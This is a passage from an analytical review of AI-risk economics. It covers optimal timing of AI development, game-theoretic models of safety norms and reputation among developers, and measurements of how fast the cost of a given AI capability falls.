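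That last number is fitted rather than measured. Gan chose the importance of arriving early so that competing labs would spend 50% of their compute on capability research, as the basic scenario assumes. No value produces that result if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, and the risk estimates in the surveys of AI researchers are below that second limit. The fitted numbers no longer apply in those cases, though competition could still speed up development.

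A foreign rival also rules out most of the 69-month delay, because with so little capability research the leading country would lose its lead after about 13.6 months. If the common rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the lowest risk it can achieve is 47%.

Requiring more safety research without limiting speed has a smaller effect. If every lab must use 25% of its compute for safety, the labs respond by putting the other 75% into capability research, leaving none to serve customers, and the risk falls only to 54%.

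*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers causes no delay, so it uses up none of the lead over a rival. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and most of the extra safety work comes early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a scenario with a lower risk at full speed. Cutting capability research as well reduces the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

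Whether the compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much customers gain when the takeoff ends. If they would then receive more than 63.5% of the compute, they would lose a lot from a delay, so the compute for safety research should come from their share. If they would receive less, some of it should come from capability research. The threshold is the same whether the original risk is 75% or 25%, but it changes with how a company uses its compute. At least 73% of one frontier lab's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. For a lab that does that much research, taking compute from capability research is the better choice whatever happens after the takeoff.

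### Deaths from waiting

In all of these models, waiting is harmful because of a rival or because customers lose services. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead considers the people who die during the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the authors of the Armstrong model, limits the analysis to the interests of people who are already alive. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If the only choice is to build it now or never, and x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

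(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever x is below 97%.

In practice people could wait for safer AI. Suppose that a fraction m of people die each year from ordinary causes, that launching superintelligence carries a risk p, and that safety research reduces p at a rate g. In a simplified version of the problem that counts only life after a successful launch, a short wait is worthwhile as long as gp is greater than m(1 − p). The best time to launch is therefore when

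p = m/(m + g)

For example, the starting risk might be 50% and m might be 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. If g is 0.1, the risk falls by about a tenth each year, and people should wait about nine years, until it reaches 20%. If g is 1, they should wait only three years, because the risk falls so quickly. If g is 0.01, they should launch at once, because too many would die waiting for a small improvement.

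Bostrom finds the same pattern in a fuller model, where very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. The best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. The best delay is longer for people who care more about the near future, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life today.

The two economic approaches agree that a short delay is enough when safety research is very productive, and that delay may do more harm than good when the research achieves almost nothing. But they recommend pausing at different times. Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This makes sense if researchers can learn much more from the finished system than from earlier ones, and if the system is reasonably safe while they study it.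 Neither condition holds in Gan's basic scenario, where three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the takeoff, so a late pause misses much of it.

Bostrom's calculation also leaves out future generations. Someone who cares about everyone who might ever live would accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction. In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left an analysis that includes future generations for later, and advises readers not to focus too much on the specific numbers. One critic in the discussion of the paper feared that people would still quote it as a reason to speed up AI. The reply was that existing people's interests may be one part of a sensible overall view.

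Damon Binder studied a similar choice in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking for humanity as a whole. Selfish developers who cared about their own survival should accept even more risk. Sharing safety methods with them might therefore fail to reduce the danger, because a developer who would otherwise have waited might launch once the methods lowered the risk.

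## Models in which reputation and norms spread safe practice

In the deadline model, the ability to build dangerous AI spreads to more developers. Safe practice can spread too. Engineers who change jobs take their testing routines with them, and customers who have seen one company's safety report may ask the next company for one. If careful habits reach new developers along with the capability, T_D could pass without a disaster.

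A norm here is a shared expectation about how responsible developers behave, for example that they will test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Developers may follow a norm because they would lose customers, partners or staff by breaking it, or because they think it is right.

### How reliable a norm has to be

If n developers can build a dangerous system and each independently keeps the norm with probability 0.99, the chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − 0.99^n.

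| Developers | Chance of at least one breach | Chance of more than three breaches | Failure rate per developer that would keep the chance of any breach at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | almost 0 | 1 in 98 |
| 100 | 63% | 2% | 1 in 1,950 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 99% | 1 in 19,500 |

If a single breach is fatal, this norm protects fairly well when there are five developers but not at all when there are a thousand. Cheaper compute increases the number of capable developers, which corresponds to moving down the table. If that number doubled every time the cost of AI halved, and the cost halved every eight months, five developers would become 100 in about 35 months and 1,000 in about 61. To keep the chance of a breach at 5%, developers would also have to halve their failure rate every eight months.

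The risk of catastrophe is lower if society can survive some breaches. A society that can survive three is probably safe with 100 developers, but not with 1,000. If each breach has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 10% even with 1,000 developers.

Developers who join late may also be less careful than the first five. Adding one developer who keeps the norm only half the time raises the chance of a breach from 5% to 52%, as much as adding 69 developers who each keep it with probability 0.99. These figures treat 0.99 as the chance that a developer keeps the norm for the whole dangerous period. If it is the chance for one year, five developers have a 39% chance of at least one breach within ten years.

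### When reputation makes restraint pay

A selfish firm may keep a norm if it expects to deal with the same rivals and customers again. In a simple model, two firms decide each year whether to keep the norm. Each earns 3 if both keep it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that firm earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single year, each firm does better by breaking the norm, whatever the other does.

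Now suppose each firm keeps the norm until the other breaks it, then breaks it every year after. Let δ be the value a firm places on next year's earnings relative to this year's. δ is lower if the firm is impatient or might not survive. Keeping the norm is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, while breaking it is worth 5 this year and 1 in every later year. Keeping it is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more.

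Breaches may also go unnoticed. If the other firm notices a breach with probability q, and cannot infer it from its own profits, the condition becomes

δ ≥ g / (g + qℓ)

where g is the immediate gain from breaking the norm and ℓ is the yearly loss once cooperation has collapsed. Both are 2 in this example. If q is 0.25, δ must be at least 0.8, and if q is 0.1, at least 0.91. If nobody can ever trace the breach, no firm that values the present more than the future has a selfish reason to hold back.

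Reputation also works better when there are few firms. Suppose n firms share a market equally while they all keep the norm. A firm that breaks it takes the whole market for a year, after which everyone's profits fall to zero. If every breach is detected, firms will keep the norm only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.99 for a hundred. The threshold rises with n because a firm with a smaller share loses less when profits collapse and gains more by taking the whole market.

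The condition fails if winning the prize ends the game. With δ at 0.9, keeping the norm forever is worth 30 in the two-firm example. A firm does better to break the norm if it could win more than 30 by doing so and would then face no rivals able to retaliate. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes a similar point about very rapid progress in AI, which could turn a long relationship between companies into something closer to a single decision.

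In the race model of Han and colleagues, some developers start safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race with a large prize, they do no better than developers who are always safe, because an unsafe rival wins before copying can hurt it. In a long race, copying helps, especially when inspectors seldom catch unsafe developers.

Reputation therefore has the most influence over a few visible companies that expect to be in business for decades. It may have less influence over the developer in the deadline model, who may be anonymous, new and indifferent to future customers.

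### Trust between companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper. They asked what makes a company willing to invest in safety when it is unsure whether its rivals will do the same. If p is the probability it gives to a rival cooperating, it should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here a is a company's payoff if both companies cooperate, b if it alone cooperates, c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both cut corners. With the one-year payoffs above (3, 0, 5 and 1), a company would cut corners however much it trusted its rival. But if lawsuits and lost customers reduced c from 5 to 2, it would cooperate whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If b also rose from 0 to 0.5, it would cooperate whenever it thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that its rival would.

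Raising p, a or b, or lowering c or d, therefore encourages cooperation. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies could do joint safety research, let outsiders see more of their work, correct false beliefs about how far their interests conflict, and reward high standards. Opening up in small steps reduces what a company can gain by cheating at any one step. Some forgiveness also helps, since a company that misreads a rival's action could otherwise set off a cycle of distrust.

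Drug companies gain a great deal from being first but do not generally race to the bottom on safety, probably because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can rarely judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. Industries can try to regulate themselves, but the nuclear power industry's scheme, generally considered more successful than the American chemical industry's, is backed by a government regulator that can impose penalties.

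### Slowing cheats and helping careful rivals

In the two-firm example, each firm punishes the other's breach by breaking the norm too, which makes the world less safe. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, gave safe developers two other options in the short race. They can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by refusing to work with it or by reporting it to the authorities and the press. They can also speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge and staff. Both options reduce their own speed.

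In the original model, when skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the middle region, where regulation helps, runs from a 33% risk of disaster to 78%. Let s be the unsafe developer's speed, W the number of steps in the race, and k the amount of speed that punishment takes from both sides. For a large prize, punishers gain ground against unsafe developers when the risk is above

1 − 1/(s + 2W/r), where r = (W − k)/(s − k)

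In a race of 100 steps, a k of 0.75 lowers the limit from 78% to 67%, and a k of 1.125 lowers it to 56%. As k approaches 1.5, the value that would stop the unsafe developer altogether, the limit falls to 33% and the whole middle region becomes safe. Punishment can therefore work even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender, because a prize that takes longer to win is worth less per round.

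Rewards lower the limit to

1 − (1 + gift − cost)/(3s)

so a developer that gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a rival's would lower it to 44%. The difficulty is that safe developers who accept help without giving any always do better than those who give it. Rewarders stay rare as a result, although they help other safe developers replace unsafe ones. Punishers have a milder version of the same problem. Once the unsafe developers are gone, punishers have no advantage over developers who are merely safe, and if they dwindle, unsafe developers can return.

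Han and colleagues prefer punishment when the risk is clearly high and rewards when the risk is unknown. They argue that cheap, severe punishment can also suppress risk-taking when the risk is below 33%, where developers earn more by being unsafe. As in the original model, they count only developers' earnings, so the case for rewards applies to ordinary commercial failures.

### Promises that developers can refuse to make

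One way to avoid punishing useful risk-taking is to punish only developers that break a promise to work safely. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two developers can agree in advance to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and a developer that refuses can work unsafely without penalty.

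Refusing still has a cost. The developers who are willing to commit take precautions only when their rival has committed as well, so a developer that refuses cannot count on racing against a slow, careful opponent. In simulations with the same speeds as before, the most common behaviour changed with the risk:

- At low risk, most developers refused the agreement and worked unsafely.
- In the lower part of the middle region, most developers made the promise, kept it and punished cheats.
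- At higher risk, most developers were safe without promising anything.

The agreement works best when punishers lose little speed. If punishment slows a cheat from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher only from 1 to 0.7, the punisher becomes the faster of the two. If punishing stops the punisher completely, some developers find it worthwhile to promise safety and then cheat. An outside institution could punish cheats instead, with similar results and without slowing the careful developer.

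The scheme suits markets where failures mainly hurt the company responsible. It helps much less in the deadline model, where one developer that refuses may be enough to cause a catastrophe. It could even increase the danger, because careful developers respond to a refusal by dropping their own precautions.

### A few influential developers

In the models described so far, every developer competes with every other, but real companies have very unequal numbers of partners, customers and imitators. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) places simulated developers on networks where each competes only with its neighbours and sometimes copies a more successful one.

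Giving all developers the same number of neighbours barely changed the results. When a few "hubs" had many more connections than the rest, unsafe development became much less common in most short races. The researchers then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In a short race with a 50% risk of disaster, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe development, and converting less connected developers afterwards had a smaller effect. In a long race, one permanently safe developer among 1,000 was usually enough to convert all the others, provided it was the largest hub.

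A handful of companies may not be able to set the standard for everyone. The hubs in the model are influential partly because they earn something from every connection, which makes them look successful and worth copying. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. A careful company that is well known but losing money might therefore have few imitators.

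A hub can also have influence without anyone copying it. A company that publishes popular open-weight models, or rents out large numbers of chips, decides what thousands of smaller developers can do. If it withholds a dangerous model or turns away a suspicious customer, it lowers n in the breach arithmetic, which is probably easier than making each developer more reliable. A norm among the few companies that could release dangerous weights may therefore protect people from developers who follow no norms.

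### Customers who depend on the press

A company can lose its reputation only if somebody finds out what it has done. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), by Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, models journalists as the only check on companies. Each user either adopts every AI product, adopts none, follows a free source that is no better than chance, or pays for careful reporting that is right with probability q.

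Only the paying users treat safe and unsafe companies differently. If safety costs a company c, and each adoption earns it b, the payoffs in the model imply that safety is profitable when the share of paying users is above

c / ((2q − 1) × b)

In one of the paper's examples, c is 0.1, b is 0.4 and the reporting is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9), so at least 31% of users must pay for good reporting. If the reporting were right only 70% of the time, about 63% would have to pay.

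With the same example's values for users, once more than about 88% of companies are safe, a user does better by trusting them all than by paying for the reporting. Unsafe companies then return, users start paying for information again, and the cycle repeats. Other populations collapse, with every company unsafe and every user refusing AI. This happened in 38.6% of the nearly 1.2 million starting mixes of users and companies tested. Smaller simulated populations, in which users and companies occasionally experimented at random, could recover from such a collapse.

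Correia da Fonseca and colleagues modeled only harm to the person using the product. Customers have a much weaker reason to avoid a company whose model works well for them but helps someone else build a weapon. Press reports published after a failure would also come too late to prevent a catastrophe that happens only once.

### Experiments with people and language models

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some support to the idea that developers respond to one another's conduct. Players reacted to their opponent's last move, and those who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more unsafe choices later. The researchers also simulated the same game with four simple strategies competing. When the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, players who were always unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start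 safe and then copy. The first developers' behaviour is especially important because copying can preserve an unsafe start as easily as a safe one.

Reputation had little chance to develop in this experiment. Races lasted nine rounds on average, and the winner's prize of 100 was far larger than the 2.4 or less that a player could earn in a round. Each player reacted to a single rival and had no record that future partners or customers could consult.

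Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, later had seven language models play the game in groups of two to five. The models differed widely in how they responded to rivals and to falling behind, and adding players did not consistently make them more or less safe. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their expected earnings, and giving them the correct arithmetic could change their choices. Using such simulations to predict how companies will behave would be premature.

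*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modelling, criticises existing race models for concentrating on contests with one winner and leaving out the social context of AI development. It suggests that shared safety tests and joint efforts to find flaws in one another's models could favour cooperation. Game theory is less useful for explaining how people come to regard such practices as normal.

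### How a norm becomes taken for granted

The best-known account of how norms spread is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. It examines international norms, such as votes for women and the ban on landmines, and describes a three-stage life cycle.

A norm begins with people called norm entrepreneurs, who persuade others that a familiar practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, whose campaign led to the Red Cross, persuaded governments that armies should spare medical staff and the wounded. Norm entrepreneurs usually need an organisation to work through, and many of their causes never get past this stage.

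If enough countries adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink thought this rarely happened before about a third of countries had joined, and that some countries mattered more than others. For example, a landmine ban needed support from countries that made landmines. A cascade follows, in which governments join largely because they want other governments and their own citizens to think well of them. About 60 countries supported the landmine ban by May 1997, and 124 signed the treaty that December.

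In the last stage, people follow the norm without thinking about it. Few governments now debate whether women should vote, for example. Laws and official routines help, as does professional training, because new doctors or engineers learn the norm along with the job.

For AI, the early stages look achievable, since a few frontier companies could probably bring a norm to its tipping point by themselves. But the number of developers keeps growing. If five developers all keep a norm and half of the next 95 adopt it, more than half of all developers will follow it, well past the third associated with a tipping point, but 47 or 48 will not. Even if 99% of developers followed a norm, which would be an extraordinary success by the standards of international politics, about ten in a thousand would not.

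People could break a norm much less often if they take it for granted, because they don't weigh whether to follow it each time. The simplest way to establish such a norm may be to build safe practice into the standard tools, so that newcomers would have to make an extra effort to avoid it. Like other cheap safety methods, this would help with careless developers but not malicious ones. Many people who download an open-weight model also never join the profession that teaches the norm.

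## Measurements of the falling cost of a given AI capability

The two-date formula depends heavily on the halving time, which researchers estimate in parts. Some measure how much computing a dollar buys, and others measure how many operations it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. These two quantities together determine the cost of training. The price of running a finished model matters mainly to people who use weights that someone else has trained.

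### Computing per dollar

The newest figures on hardware are in *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (uncertainty range 36–66%), so it doubled about every 1.7 years. By an older estimate, it doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021.

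Computing per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then grew faster as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. The average growth rate also describes large companies better than small ones, partly because it includes chips that Google and Amazon get at close to the cost of making them. By the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 2.5 times as much computing as at the start of 2023, but a dollar spent on Nvidia's older H100 chips bought only 25% more. An unregulated developer who could get only older chips would have gained much less than the average.

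### Operations for a given performance

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and track the fewest operations needed to reach it each year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times fewer operations, so the number needed had halved about every 15 months. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems from 2012 to 2023. It found that the operations needed halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold reduction a year. This became the standard figure, but it covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

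Most newer estimates are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a 3.5-fold reduction a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many tests on a single scale, and its main estimate was sixfold a year. It also compared individual models, but such comparisons are noisy. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 244 million in a year, so the difference probably has more to do with how the two companies trained their models than with progress during that month.

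The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at models from 2023 to 2025. It found that the training compute needed for a given capability fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. At those rates, it halves about every three months or every two months, respectively. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute.

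A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* doubted the method because the results for different levels of performance ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Developers of newer models may also have trained them with the benchmarks in mind. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to running. The post already gave a lower final estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 200.

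Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, reviews all this work and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Its author, Anson Ho, who also worked on the 2024 study, acknowledges that the study wrongly assumed every company had equally good methods at any given time. One critic estimates that progress could be up to nine times slower than that study found. Ho also thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data.

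The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how soon someone can match an existing model with less compute. Others want to know how much the leaders gain from better methods. Catch-up may be faster because a follower can use distillation, while the first developer to reach a capability has no stronger model to copy. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training compute.

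### The price of running a model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running models on standard tests from April 2024 to late 2025. The price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. On a test of difficult science questions, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

Estimates that the price of a given AI capability falls as much as 900-fold a year use the price per token, a short piece of text. Newer models often write far more tokens before they answer, so the price of a finished answer falls more slowly. Competition between sellers also causes some of the fall. To separate this from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can offer, and removed the effect of cheaper chips. That left a reduction of about threefold a year from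 better methods.

The total cost of testing the newest models stayed flat or rose, because these models are larger and reason for longer. But running a model is already cheap enough for some kinds of misuse. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* cites a paper in which language models wrote working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) for about $24 each.

### Why large developers get there first

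The cost of training the ImageNet program fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200, which means it halved about every six months. Pilz and colleagues cite separate measurements showing that the number of operations needed for that accuracy halved every nine months and that chip performance per dollar doubled every two years. Together, these trends would halve the cost every six and a half months, which is close to the observed rate.

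This is the access effect. To see the performance effect as well, suppose one developer spends $1 million on training and another spends $100 million. If better methods cut the operations needed to a third each year and chips improve by 49% a year, each dollar buys about 4.5 times as much effective compute every year. Effective compute counts a more efficient method as extra operations. After 37 months, the smaller developer can match what the larger one can do today.

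But the larger developer also gets more for its money, so it is still 100 times ahead. It has probably increased its spending too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the larger developer would be about 4,700 times ahead by the time the smaller one reached the larger one's old position.

Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest developers to reach dangerous capabilities first. Governments could then focus on a few companies for a while, and those companies could test for dangers and warn others. Extra compute matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute gains almost nothing.

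### Whether cheap models catch up

Language models may have a ceiling too. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on a small fixed budget will eventually come close to the best ones. They start from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is effective compute, and A and α are constants. L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. With α at 0.155, ten times as much compute removes only 30% of the avoidable loss.

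Now compare a developer who spends $1,000 every year with one who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. The paper assumes that chips improve 1.4-fold and methods 2.8-fold a year for both. The first developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the second's 14-fold. If the avoidable loss is 1 at the start, the gap between them after t years is

3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)

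which is roughly 0.81^t − 0.66^t. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap has to close in the end. It first grows to 0.24 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.10 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. The gap in compute never stops growing, but the richer developer has less and less avoidable loss left to remove.

The timing is uncertain. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, the gap would be widest after nine or ten years instead of three. The evidence from real models is also mixed. On one test of general knowledge, models that are cheap to run had nearly caught up with the best. When the researchers used a model's size as a rough guide to its training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

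The argument would fail if models stopped learning mainly from a fixed body of human writing. Developers now also train models on text written by other AIs and use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever works. These methods could teach models skills that no amount of human text would, and the formula may not apply to them. A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability. Very little text involves arithmetic, for instance, so a model that has learned to add predicts text only slightly better than one that has not.

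The result also depends on how people measure ability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure without one, it generally closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow.

If a model gets each step of a task wrong with probability ε, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. At those odds, a cheap model with a 1% error rate can manage 69 steps, and a frontier model with a 0.1% error rate can manage 693. Some years later, the cheap model's error rate might be 0.1% and the frontier model's 0.001%. The gap in error rates would have shrunk from 0.9 percentage points to about 0.1, but the gap in task length would have grown, because the cheap model could manage 693 steps and the frontier model about 69,000.

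Which measure is right makes little difference to the deadline itself, because a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, is a fixed threshold. A small developer whose effective compute keeps growing should eventually cross it, even if the leaders pull further ahead. The choice of measure matters more for judging whether the leaders will stay far enough ahead to defend everyone else once that happens.

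### Gains that need large amounts of compute

The calculations above assume that a better method helps every developer by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small language models with and without various improvements. Researchers had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the tested improvements made models only 7.9 times more efficient, and adding published estimates for other improvements still left the total gain below 100-fold.

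Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, which replaced an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly typical of notable AI models in 2023 but far below the largest, extending this trend and including the other improvements gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. About 88% of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more at large scale.

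At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain since 2012 might be only 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips. If so, halving times measured at the frontier would greatly overstate progress at that scale.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, similarly found that three improvements that work at any scale together made small models 3.5 times more efficient, while methods designed for large models gave small ones no benefit or made them worse. One such method, multi-query attention, saves memory, which hardly matters until a model is big enough to run short of it. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, suggests that methods designed for large models account for perhaps 99% of the total historical efficiency gain. Small developers may also struggle to discover these methods, although they can use them once someone else publishes them.

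*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. Capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. If A rises from 10 to 20, the capability of a developer with a T of 100 rises from 1,000 to 2,000, while that of a developer with a T of 5 stays at 25. But the paper suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If they had been short of compute, they might have found methods that helped small developers more.

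There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with less than about 10^17 FLOP and extrapolated the trend to more than 10^22 FLOP, a factor of over 100,000. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for gains that depend on scale in data from existing models and found hardly any.

"Small" also means something very different here than in the deadline model. At the price *Meek Models* assumes, 10^17 operations per dollar, a training run of 10^16 FLOP costs ten cents. A developer with $10 million could afford about 10^24 FLOP, far more than the largest runs in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation. Such a developer can already benefit from most past improvements, and would fall behind only if future ones needed even more compute.

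The choice of starting point is probably a bigger problem for the deadline model. A modern transformer appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, simply because developers keep using more compute, but it stays about twice as efficient as an earlier transformer. A future dangerous system will presumably use a transformer or something better from the start, so the savings from inventing the transformer will not make it any cheaper to copy. MIRI's comparison largely avoids this problem because it uses models from 2023 onwards, when transformers were already standard. It still shows a rapid fall in cost, probably due in large part to better data and distillation.

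If efficiency gains depend on scale, that would also affect MIRI's draft treaty, which assumes that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, calculates that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. A limit on training might therefore stay effective for longer than MIRI expects, with less need for a ban on research. But the treaty's limit is a million times higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the benefit could be much smaller. Forethought also argues that suppressing research would be difficult if training runs kept growing, because even a clumsy version of a good method would then stand out.

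### Cheaper AI and larger budgets

Many commentators expected AI companies to buy fewer chips after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model with unusually little compute, but an Epoch AI essay from early 2025 argued that they would buy more. Better methods make a large training run more worthwhile, because it produces a more capable model. They also make AI cheaper to use, so customers may use it for work they would otherwise pay people to do.

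Whether total spending on AI rises depends on how easily AI can replace other things people buy. Computing became more than a trillion times cheaper between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of the economy once most customers had what they needed. Spending on AI could follow the same path if AI remains mainly a tool for routine questions. If AI can do most human work, spending has far more room to grow, since wages make up about 60% of US GDP.

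So far, spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold while methods have improved, so efficiency does not have to reduce spending. But efficiency may not have caused the increase, because investors could have become more enthusiastic for other reasons. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a more direct reason to expect a rebound. In a passage Josephson quotes, he says companies put all the savings from efficiency into training smarter models.

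In the deadline model, the rebound means the developer's budget, B, may grow as C falls. With the threefold annual reduction used above, a developer that starts with $10 million and raises its spending 3.5-fold a year, as frontier companies do, could afford a $1 billion system after 20 months instead of 37.

### How far to trust the halving time

With chips improving by 49% a year, the deadline for the developer with a fixed $10 million varies widely across Epoch AI's range of estimates for how fast methods improve.

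| Yearly reduction in operations needed | Halving time of the cost | Wait until a $1 billion system costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of the range) | 7.6 months | 51 months |
| 3-fold (the older standard estimate) | 5.6 months | 37 months |
| 10-fold (best guess) | 3.1 months | 20 months |
| 50-fold (high end of the range) | 1.9 months | 13 months |

The faster rates are more plausible once somebody has built the system, because followers can then learn from its answers. If the developer keeps the system secret or restricts access to it, followers lose much of that advantage, and one of the slower rates is probably a better guide.

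The formula is much less reliable before anyone has built the system. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* pointed out that efficiency may improve fastest before a capability first appears. Methods from ten years earlier might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to reach that capability, if they could reach it at all. A trend fitted to existing models cannot predict when such an improvement will come.

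Progress also comes in jumps, as it did with the transformer and the Blackwell chips, so a forecast for the next year or two can be badly wrong even if the long-term average is right. The average may also change over longer periods. If many improvements help only at larger scale, a slowdown in frontier spending would also slow the fall in costs for everyone else.

It is therefore reasonable to assume a single halving time when the capability already exists, the developer has millions of dollars and the wait is a few years. Even then, current measurements support only a range of roughly one to four years for the $1 billion example.

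## Measurements of how soon open models match the frontier

A developer who trains the system from scratch must wait one to four years, but someone who downloads the weights can skip the wait. DeepSeek published the weights of its V4-Pro model in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training it took almost 10^25 FLOP, roughly ten times what $10 million buys at the price assumed in *Meek Models*. Running the model is far cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had V4-Pro attack a simulated company network. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the cost of one long attempt at $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices.

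Estimates of the lag, L, which sets the downloader's deadline, have mostly ranged from three months to ten since late 2025.

### How to measure a lag

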